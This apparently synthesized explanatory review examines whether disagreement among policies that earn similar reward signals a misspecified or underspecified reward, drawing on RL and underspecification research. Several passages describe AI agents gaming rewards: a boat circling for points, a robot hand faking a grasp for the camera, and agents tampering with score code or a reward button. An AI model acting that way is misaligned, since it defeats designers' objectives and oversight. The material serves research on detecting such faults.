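# Disagreement among high-reward policies as a warning sign of misspecified objectives

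## Why would policies that earn the same reward behave differently?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that picks its action in each situation. Two policies trained on the same reward can earn almost exactly the same score yet behave very differently. When they do, the reward doesn't fully determine how the program should behave. The designer may have forgotten something important, or the difference may not matter. It is an open question whether designers can use such disagreement as a warning of a faulty reward, and how far they should trust it.

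*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is the list of rooms it cleans, so there are eight possible policies, from no rooms to all three. If the robot earns 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, a policy that cleans the attic and the kitchen earns a total of 4, called its return. In longer tasks, the return is the sum of rewards over many steps, usually with less weight on later ones. When outcomes depend on chance, designers compare policies by their average return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which have one fixed action for each situation, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability.

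The true objective is what the owner of the house wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the reward the robot trains on. Designers rarely choose a proxy out of carelessness. A video service may care about its users' well-being, for example, but well-being is hard to measure, so engineers use clicks or watch-time instead (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*).

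### Four faults

Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. This proxy reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner would prefer the latter. A reward that ranks some behaviours differently from the true objective is misspecified. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The designers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but scored about 20 percent more than human players. Pan and colleagues trace such faults to giving the right criteria the wrong weights, using a different measure of the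 same thing (such as average speed in place of commuting time), or using a measure that covers only part of the relevant domain.

Some reversals are harmless. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the robot earns 1 for each, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen. But the policy with the highest proxy return still cleans the whole house, which is what the owner wants. The reversal matters only if training stops early, because it affects only lower-ranked policies.

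An underspecified reward has a different defect: it scores two behaviours equally although the true objective does not. Let the owner reward the attic and the bedroom and forget the kitchen. In this case, Skalse and colleagues show, a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return. Yet cleaning two rooms and cleaning all three both earn 2, and nothing in the reward favours the third room. (The attic-only reward has this defect as well as the other one. A single reward can be both misspecified and underspecified.)

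*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives an example of two policies that earn nearly the same reward. A robot moves around a floor of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and one bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and a cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that binned the dirt averaged 23.9 on the sensor, and a policy that hid it averaged 24.0. On the true measure, which counts dirt delivered to the bin, the first policy scored 3.6 and the second scored 0.

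Underspecification can also arise when people teach by example. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a case in which someone shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The demonstrations then leave unclear how much that distance matters.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses "misspecified" more broadly, for any reward with at least one optimal policy that breaks the user's expectations, which would cover the forgotten kitchen too. Keeping the terms separate is still useful here, because a tie and a reversal look different when one compares policies.

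*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. That process includes the code that computes the reward, the sensors that feed the code, and often people whose feedback trains it. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score, however sensible the scoring rule.

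Reward tampering is not sharply distinct from ordinary reward hacking, which means earning high proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that people rewarded for grasping an object, which they judged from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it. This could count as exploiting a poor reward or as tampering with its input. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking, which seems the practical choice.

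Finally, a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The training levels had given them no way to distinguish "reach the coin" from "run right". Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of those levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that such failures can occur even when all the feedback in training is correct.

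From the outside this looks much like an underspecified reward, but it needs a different fix. The CoinRun reward already distinguished the two goals, so a designer who noticed something odd and inspected the reward would find no flaw in it. The agents needed training levels where pursuing one goal earned a different reward from pursuing the other. Osei's sensor, however, could not have distinguished a clean cell from a covered one whatever the training levels.

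### The high-reward set

The high-reward set contains every policy π whose average return V(π) is within a stated margin ε of the best achievable return V*, so that V* − V(π) ≤ ε. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, add that one must also say whether the candidates are all conceivable policies or only those that a given training pipeline would produce. The difference is large in practice. A designer who trains twenty networks has a small sample of the pipeline's output, and behaviours that the pipeline seldom produces will hardly appear in it.

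Similarly, many different statistical models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, and *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) applies the idea to policies.

The set usually has many members, partly because some policies earn exactly the same reward. With the attic-only reward, four of the robot's eight policies share the top score, since cleaning or skipping the other two rooms doesn't change the score. Shihab and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every step earns 1 regardless of the action, so every policy is optimal.

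A task may also have several equally good solutions. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid between opposite corners, avoiding two walls and two pits. The shortest route takes eight steps and earns a return of 9.3. Eight routes of that length can be counted on the map, and all earn the same return.

Policies can also differ by chance. Training starts from random network weights and uses randomly generated situations, and a number called the seed determines both. Shah and colleagues note that when two policies do equally well in training, which one emerges depends on these random effects and on the model's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others.

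Lastly, training seldom reaches the optimum, so it can produce policies that a perfect optimiser would reject. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that the coin lies away from the right-hand end in one training level out of a hundred. A policy that always runs right loses at most 0.01 of its average return, so training that can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best return may stop at this policy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that when the share of training situations that distinguish two goals is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal. They also prove that training against the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best prevents this. That proof assumes the reward is reliable in those situations, which a designer who suspects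 the reward cannot take for granted.

### The proposal and its three outcomes

The proposal examined here uses this multiplicity to look for problems in the reward. Developers would train many policies on the same proxy reward, varying at least the seed, and set aside those that score clearly below the best. They would then put the rest in the same situations, compare what they do, and treat large differences as a reason to inspect the reward. The method is attractive because no step requires measuring the true objective.

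A common way to measure how much two policies differ is to compare their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records the share of time it spends on each pair of situation and action, usually with less weight on later steps. The total variation distance between two occupancy measures is half the sum of their absolute differences, and it runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap. If two cleaning robots spend their time identically except for a tenth of it, when one bins dirt and the other lays rugs, the distance between them is 0.1. That distance is modest, but the difference decides whether the house gets clean, so size alone cannot show whether a difference matters. The occupancy measure also leaves out what a policy would do in situations it never reaches, so an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right may be indistinguishable on the original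 CoinRun levels. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* reports that policies can also match in all observable behaviour while relying on different features internally, a difference that comparing behaviour cannot detect.

Sometimes the disagreement reveals a fault in the objective. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, varying only the random seed. They then gave each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was green, many agents went to the line and others to the gem, and most navigated as capably as before. The split exposed a gap in training, which had never settled whether the target was a colour or a shape. The agents probably chose differently because they detected the target in different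 colour channels, rather than because some had learned colour and others shape. Screens make yellow from red and green light, and some agents seem to have learned to spot the target in the image's red channel and others in the green.

The amount of disagreement depended on the test. When a red line replaced the green one, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, so a designer who had tried only that pair would have seen little disagreement. Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. In another batch of 512 agents, exactly one was both highly competent and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line.

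Sometimes the disagreement is harmless. Jueng's eight routes cross different cells, but the choice between them doesn't matter if the only goal is for the agent to arrive. Whether the disagreement is harmless depends on the true objective, which can't be determined from the routes alone. If one of the cells contained a flower bed that the designer forgot to mention, the same eight routes would be evidence of an underspecified reward.

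Policies sometimes agree on the wrong behaviour, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from several seeds consistently ran past the coin. Even when two behaviours earn the same reward, policies may all learn the same one. When Osei trained a network on the sensor's reward, it covered dirt and delivered none. Random exploration soon finds covering, which takes one action, but delivery takes a long sequence of actions. Osei reports only one such network, but a hundred more might well do the same.

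Jueng shows that training runs can agree whether or not they have found the best policy. Raising the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +20 made the pit the best destination in the grid, and all ten training runs ended there. With a pit reward of +5, the goal was still worth more from the starting cell (6.38, against about 4.0 for the pit), but all ten runs again ended in a pit, because the pit is nearer and falling into it ends the attempt before the agent has found the goal. Those ten policies all fall well short of the optimum, but a designer who did not know the optimum and measured the margin from the best policy found would keep all ten and see them agree. Jueng could tell the two cases apart only by computing the optimal policy exactly, which is easy on 25 cells but infeasible for most tasks where a designer would want the warning.

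## What has research on underspecification found about models that score alike?

Most measurements of models that score alike come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs labelled with what they show. Developers then test the trained model on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline (the data, the type of model and the training procedure) underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out examples but behave differently in use. The pipeline has no basis for choosing among these models, so arbitrary details of training decide which one it returns. The term here applies to the whole pipeline,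 but an underspecified reward has a similar defect, since policies can earn the same reward and still differ in ways that matter.

A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Infected people pass on a disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 5 percent. D'Amour and colleagues found fitted pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

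### Earlier findings

Breiman (2001) described this problem in *Statistical Modeling* before it was called underspecification. He named it the "Rashomon effect", after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from 30 variables, and Breiman observed that many of the resulting models usually come within 1 percent of the lowest error, though they differ in which variables appear to matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from new random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was concerned about explanation, because when many models fit equally well, a good fit is a poor reason to believe that any one of them describes the world correctly.

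*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures how much similarly accurate models disagree about individual people. It compares the most accurate model of a given type with every competitor whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change under any single competitor. In one example, 100 points fall into four equal groups, and no linear rule can get more than three of the groups right. Four rules tie at 75 correct answers, each failing on a different group. Any two of them differ on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. Every point's prediction depends on the choice of rule, so the ambiguity is 100 percent.

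Marx and colleagues then measured ambiguity and discrepancy on real data about criminal defendants, where the task was to predict rearrest. Using an exact search over all linear classifiers, they found an ambiguity of 44 percent and a discrepancy of 17 percent among competitors at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the best. They also fitted 1,100 models in an ordinary way, varying only how strongly the fitting penalised large coefficients, and found an ambiguity of just 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. They conclude that such a pool can detect conflicting models but can't rule them out. A designer who trains a hundred policies has a pool of this kind and no exact search to check it against. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists decision trees and some other simple model classes as ones where researchers can enumerate the near-best models. For neural networks, they have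 to search or sample.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that changing only the random seed can change how a model generalizes. They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1 percent of answers on average.

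The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that defeat a common shortcut, which is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would score 50. But no copy scored above 4 percent when the first sentence was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and the second wrongly made the senators the helpers. Someone who compared the copies without knowing the correct answers would have noticed the problem with swaps but missed the worse one with passives, because there the copies nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

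The disagreement over the swaps was probably more than noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 copies. The copies that handled such sentences relatively well and those that relied on shared words were in separate basins of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the training error for every setting of the weights. Gradually changing the weights from one group's to the other's produces worse models along the way, which suggests that training had found two different solutions to the task.

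### Retraining with only the seed changed

D'Amour and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure. They retrain a model several times, changing only the seed or another small detail, and confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal. They then apply stress tests, which check requirements the ordinary test does not cover. A stress test may score a model separately on subgroups, use data from a new source, or alter an input in a way that should not change the answer.

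Variation on a stress test isn't enough by itself to show underspecification, so the researchers also ask whether it is large compared with variation on the ordinary test, whether the ordinary score predicts it, and whether the models differ systematically rather than by luck. The table gives four of their results. The standard deviation measures how far a typical model lies from the average.

| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
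|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, ResNet-50 network | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Image recognition, larger BiT network | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Rating how similar two sentences are, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with US employment figures: 0.3 to 0.7 |
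| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of gender associations with US employment figures: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The gender tests measure whether a model treats "a doctor" as closer to "a man" than to "a woman", and whether such associations follow the actual share of women in each job. Some copies showed this pattern much more strongly than others. Its strength was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task, so a model does not need the stereotype to do the task well. The researchers produced the 100 copies by further training five separately pretrained versions of BERT with 20 seeds each. The results also depended on the pretrained version, especially for pronouns, so a team that starts every run from the same pretrained model misses one source of variation.

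The medical results are similar but less decisive. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random start of the last training stage. The models' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth. Accuracy among ten models for diagnosing skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could explain this for all but one type, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

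Noise from a finite test set can easily be mistaken for a difference between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment that trained a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the standard deviation would fall only from 2.24 to 2.08. Most of the variation among the smaller models therefore came from the particular test set, while most of the variation among the larger ones reflected real differences. Comparisons of policies on a few dozen episodes have the same problem.

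The effect persists in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes a speech-recognition system built on a language model and trained with six random seeds. On held-out recordings like those in training, the six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest.

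D'Amour and colleagues think their procedure understates the problem, because they mostly changed only seeds. Developers also choose a learning rate, a batch size and a way of representing the data, often for convenience, and any of these choices may lead training to a different solution. The researchers also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, varying which variant they picked from each group of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. A model's rank on British test subjects was only weakly correlated with its rank on non-British ones (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

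### Which kinds of randomness produce disagreement

A seed usually controls several random choices. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of them: the network's starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For each source of randomness, they trained a pool of 100 networks in which only that source varied. They also trained a further pool in which all three varied. They used three data sets of numerical measurements and two of images. They kept the networks in each pool whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, and counted the test inputs on which at least two of those networks disagreed. They did this for ten tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

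On the numerical data, near-best networks disagreed on the most inputs when they differed in their starting weights, although fewer of these networks came close to the best because their accuracy varied more. Changing the order of examples or the dropout pattern produced larger groups of near-best networks that mostly agreed. These larger groups showed less disagreement even though adding a network to a group can never reduce the number of inputs on which some pair disagrees. The number of near-best models is therefore not a reliable measure of how differently they behave.

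On the images, the three sources differed much less. The data set mattered more. Near-best networks disagreed on up to about half the images in CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), but usually on under a fifth of those in Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Apicella and colleagues used one kind of network for the numerical data and another for the images, so they can't tell whether the data or the network explains why starting weights mattered less on the images. They also warn that 100 networks gave stable estimates in their settings but may not be enough elsewhere.

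Results for language models differ somewhat. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model under each of three conditions. Varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in loss (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 0.0076, varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072, and varying both gave 0.0082. This suggests that either source alone produces nearly as much variation as both together. But five runs is a small sample, and variation in scores does not measure variation in behaviour, as the networks in the other study show.

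*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared behaviour more directly, using the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to each next word or word fragment. The models first became more alike, then sharply less so. Later in training the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was stronger on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. If policies built on large models follow the same pattern, they will differ mainly in rare situations, so comparing them in routine ones will show little.

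### Policies that behave identically but differ inside

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* brings this work closer to reinforcement learning. The task is to drive a simulated taxi, picking up and delivering passengers without running out of fuel. The researchers computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and recorded its action in every situation. They then trained 100 networks, each from a different seed, to imitate those actions.

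Where passengers appear is partly random, so watching a few runs can't prove that two policies behave alike. The researchers instead used a program that works out every situation a policy can reach and the probability of each transition. They found that 82 of the 100 policies behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups, each with its own behavior, and all 18 failed at least some of the time.

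The 82 networks differed internally. The researchers measured how strongly each input affected a network's choice and ranked the inputs by importance. The fuel level ranked second in some networks, while one of the taxi's coordinates ranked second in others. To see whether such differences mattered, the researchers tested five of the identically behaving policies, with different rankings, on longer versions of the task. With six jobs, three of the five still always succeeded, and the others succeeded with probabilities of 0.875 and 0.5. With seven, the five probabilities were 1, 0.94, 0.18, 0 and 0. With eight, only one policy ever succeeded, with a probability of 0.23. The optimal policy always completes even the longest version, which has ten jobs.

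This is probably because the number of finished jobs is one of the inputs, so a longer task puts the networks in situations missing from their training data. The case is discouraging for anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning, because the five policies showed no behavioural disagreement at all on the original task but differed greatly once the task changed. Combining them by majority vote was only a partial remedy. The vote always completed seven jobs but never eight, although one of its members sometimes completed eight. The networks also copied an expert and never trained on a reward, so the experiment shows that policies can differ in ways that their behaviour on the original task doesn't reveal, but not how often reward training produces such policies.

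### What carries over to rewards

The finding also applies well to policies that earn similarly high reward. Retinal models diverged on images from a new camera, much as agents chose differently between a yellow gem and a green line. A reward model trained on human judgements can be underspecified in the same way.

The main difference from the reward case is that McCoy and colleagues knew the right answer to every test question, so they could tell a copy that scored 66 percent from one that scored 0. With a reward, there may be no such answers to check against. A designer who sees 60 policies do one thing and 40 another then knows only that they differ. Going with the majority would not be safe, because most BERT copies were wrong on a typical question. The average copy got only 19 percent of the swapped sentences right.

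Some stress tests require less knowledge. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, then shifted the recorded time of day. A model that relied on the patient's physiology should have changed its predictions little. Two models that differed only in seed both changed their predictions, but one changed far more, and the changes were mostly for different patients or at different moments. This test requires knowing only that the hour should matter little, not which patients will fall ill, although the researchers note that kidney function varies somewhat over the day. The designer of a cleaning robot could likewise repaint the walls and see which policies change. But such a test covers only features that the designer has already judged irrelevant, so it would not remind the designer of a kitchen they had forgotten.

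When each question has one right answer, as in classification, two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Marx and colleagues prove that if the best model has error rate R and a competitor has at most R + ε, the two can disagree on at most 2R + ε of the cases. With an error rate of 1 percent and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, that is 3 percent. Similar rewards don't limit disagreement between policies in this way, because different policies can be equally good. Jueng's eight shortest routes, for example, differ without any of them being a mistake. Policies can therefore disagree a great deal on the task they trained on without anything being wrong, which makes false warnings more likely than in classification.

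In both settings, comparing models can miss a fault that they all share. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink helps to predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model has to use it, and retraining would give the same fault each time. The researchers call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, which shows up as differences between retrained models. A misspecified reward is more like a structural failure. The CoastRunners score favoured circling over finishing, so better training on it would have produced more boats that circle.

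Even when a task is underspecified, the solutions often show no disagreement. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding models were given task descriptions that left something open, and ten programs were sampled for each. On one standard set of problems, the ten programs could not be distinguished by their behavior in 50.3 to 73.0 percent of these tasks, depending on the benchmark version and the model. Each set of ten came from a single trained model, which makes agreement more likely than it would be among separately trained ones, so these percentages do not estimate how often policies would agree. They do show that when solutions share a default, their agreement can hide a gap in the task description.

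A further result suggests how a designer who suspects a fault could tell underspecification from misspecification. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if a pipeline is only underspecified, adding the missing requirement should not reduce the ordinary score, because some of the equally good models already meet it. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary data. Similarly, a robot with a reward for the attic and bedroom loses none of that reward if its owner also insists on the kitchen. But insisting that the boat finish the race would have lowered its score. A clear drop in the old reward therefore points to misspecification, provided that training has found the best policy under the new requirement. Training may not find it. With Osei's sensor, binning the dirt earned almost as much as hiding it, yet the trained network never learned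 to bin it.

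## What does disagreement prove about a reward, and what does it leave unknown?

A designer who has trained twenty robots on one reward needs a way to measure how differently they behave. Researchers compare the actions policies choose, the situations they get into, or selected features of the outcome. Each measure misses some differences, and two measures can rank the same pairs of policies in opposite orders. One of them, the total variation distance between occupancy measures, also limits how far two policies can differ on the true objective, even when nobody can measure it.

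### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement compares the probabilities two policies give to each action in the same situations. If one robot always turns left at a junction and another does so 90 percent of the time, the total variation distance between their choices is 0.1. The overall score is an average over situations, so it depends on which ones the designer picks, and these can include some that neither robot would reach by itself. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the comparison is impossible when agents have different sets of actions, as a wheeled robot and a legged one would.

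A larger problem is that how much policies differ in their actions can be a poor guide to how much their results differ. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, describe a simulated football team with one idle player far from the attack. If that player starts acting randomly, an action-based measure can show a large difference even though the team's strategy hasn't changed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that a small difference in actions had a large effect on simulated diabetes patients. Their proxy reward favoured saving money on insulin, and a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than a reference policy left typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

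Small differences between policies accumulate because each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken. A walker with a 1 percent chance per step of permanently leaving the path will leave it in 63 percent of runs within 100 steps. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) proves a limit on this drift. If two policies' choices differ by δ on average in the situations one of them visits, their occupancy measures differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. With γ = 0.99 that number is 100, so policies whose choices differ by 0.001 on average can have occupancy measures that differ by up to 0.1. Total reward adds up over the same 100 steps, so the limit on the difference in total reward includes a second factor of 100.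 *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives a three-state example in which the loss does grow with the square of the number of steps.

Occupancy measures reflect such consequences, but they leave out situations that a policy never reaches and give little weight to rare ones. Shihab and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the agent enters one of many branches at random, and each policy behaves unusually on just one of them. With 1,000 branches, the occupancy measures of any two of these policies are only about 0.0013 apart. An auditor who checked one situation at a time would need at least 899 checks for a 90 percent chance of identifying the policy in use.

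Total variation distance also treats two situations as either identical or different, however close they are. Fu and colleagues drew five shortest routes across a five-by-five grid. One follows the boundary and shares no cells with two of the others, so total variation distance places it equally far from both. A person would see one of those two as more similar to it, because both keep towards the upper edge. The researchers prefer measures that account for how far apart the situations are, such as the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one policy's visits into the other's. This distance was 5.7 between two routes near the diagonal and 11.3 between one of these and the boundary route, which matches human judgement. Some action-based scores gave the opposite order.

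Occupancy measures are also hard to estimate outside small grids. One method in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) divides each dimension of the state into ten bins, computes the share of each policy's visits that fall in each combination of bins, and takes the total variation distance between the two policies' shares. Six dimensions give a million combinations, so two batches of runs from the same policy may hardly overlap. A designer should therefore first measure the distance between two such batches, and count only larger distances as real differences between policies.

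The remaining option is to compare a few features of the outcome, such as where the robot finishes or how much dirt it delivers. This takes little computation and ignores irrelevant detail, but it misses anything that isn't on the list, and a designer who left the kitchen out of the reward will probably leave it off the list too. *AutoQD* (2025) avoids hand-picked features by deriving them from occupancy measures. It represents each policy as a list of numbers, so that policies with similar occupancy measures get similar lists, and then reduces the lists to a few dimensions. The designer still has to choose how close two situations must be to count as similar.

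### What occupancy distance guarantees

Suppose the true reward R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s always lies between 0 and 1. Let d(s, a) be the share of time a policy spends on that pair. The policy's normalised value is then its average true reward per step:

V = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

For two policies with occupancy measures d₁ and d₂, the difference in value is

V₁ − V₂ = Σ [d₁(s, a) − d₂(s, a)] R(s, a)

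This is largest if R is 1 wherever the first policy spends more time than the second, and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the first policy's total surplus of time on those pairs. Each policy's shares add up to 1, so the surplus on some pairs must equal the deficit on the others, and each is half the summed absolute difference. That is the total variation distance, TV. The same argument works with the policies swapped, so

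|V₁ − V₂| ≤ TV(d₁, d₂)

Xu and colleagues prove a version for total reward, where the limit also grows with the range of the reward and the number of steps that count.

Two policies that are close together are therefore about equally good or equally bad, though the bound doesn't determine which. Reviewing one policy carefully can then save the work of reviewing the others. If a review puts one robot's true value at 0.8 and every other robot is within 0.05 of it, none of them can have a true value below 0.75.

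High disagreement between two policies means their true values could differ, but doesn't prove that they do. For any two policies that differ, the gap in true value is as large as the bound allows if the true reward is 1 exactly where the first policy spends more time than the second, and zero if the true reward is the same everywhere.

How small a distance must be to be reassuring depends on the task. Suppose two robots make the same nine moves, then one steps into its goal and the other stops short. They are 0.1 apart. If only arriving matters, the successful robot's normalised value is also 0.1, because only one of its ten moves earns anything. A distance of 0.1 can therefore allow for the whole difference between success and failure. The bound also covers only what the record of situations and actions contains. If the designer cares whether a vase is still intact at the end, but the record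 holds only the robot's current position, the true objective may not be a function of the recorded pairs.

### One grid, four versions

A robot starts in the top left cell of a 6×6 grid and has ten moves. Its reward is 1 for reaching the bottom right corner and 0 otherwise. The robot needs five moves right and five down, in any order, so there are 252 shortest paths, all of which get a reward of 1. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of them. The distance between two paths is the share of their moves that differ in cell or direction, and it averages 0.74 over all pairs.

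In version (a), the designer cares only that the robot arrives. The proxy reward matches the true objective, so all the disagreement is harmless.

In version (b), a fragile object stands two cells right and two cells down from the start, and the designer forgot to include it in the reward. There are 6 ways to reach that cell and 20 ways to continue from it, so 120 of the 252 paths hit the object. Hitting it doesn't slow the robot or change its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an example of the same defect, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase on the way.

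The average distance in version (b) is still 0.74. The individual distances also can't be used to tell which differences matter. A path that goes right and then down is at the maximum distance of 1 from a path that goes down and then right, yet both miss the object. Two paths that differ only at one corner are just 0.2 apart, but one may hit the object while the other misses it. If the robot's record included whether the object was intact, the average would rise to 0.80, but a designer who had forgotten the object probably wouldn't have recorded its condition.

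Version (b) depends on an exact tie, which a small change in reward could break. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses another 6×6 grid, based on one in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where a box blocks the direct route to the goal. Pushing the box straight down leaves it stuck in a corner and earns a visible reward of 45. A detour that pushes it sideways earns 43. The true score deducts 10 for the stuck box, so the direct route has a true score of only 35. A designer with a margin of 2 would accept either route, but thorough training would favour the direct one. All the policies could then agree on the harmful route, even though the designer had again forgotten an object.

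In version (c), the starting cell contains a button that tampers with the reward. Each step holding it adds 0.2 to the recorded total, so a robot that holds it for all ten steps earns 2. Reaching the corner takes all ten moves, so a robot that does so can't hold the button. Every fully trained robot holds the button, and the distance between any two of them is 0. The value bound correctly implies that they are equally good, since none of them reaches the corner. If the button were in the middle of the grid, the robots might disagree, but only about which route to take to it.

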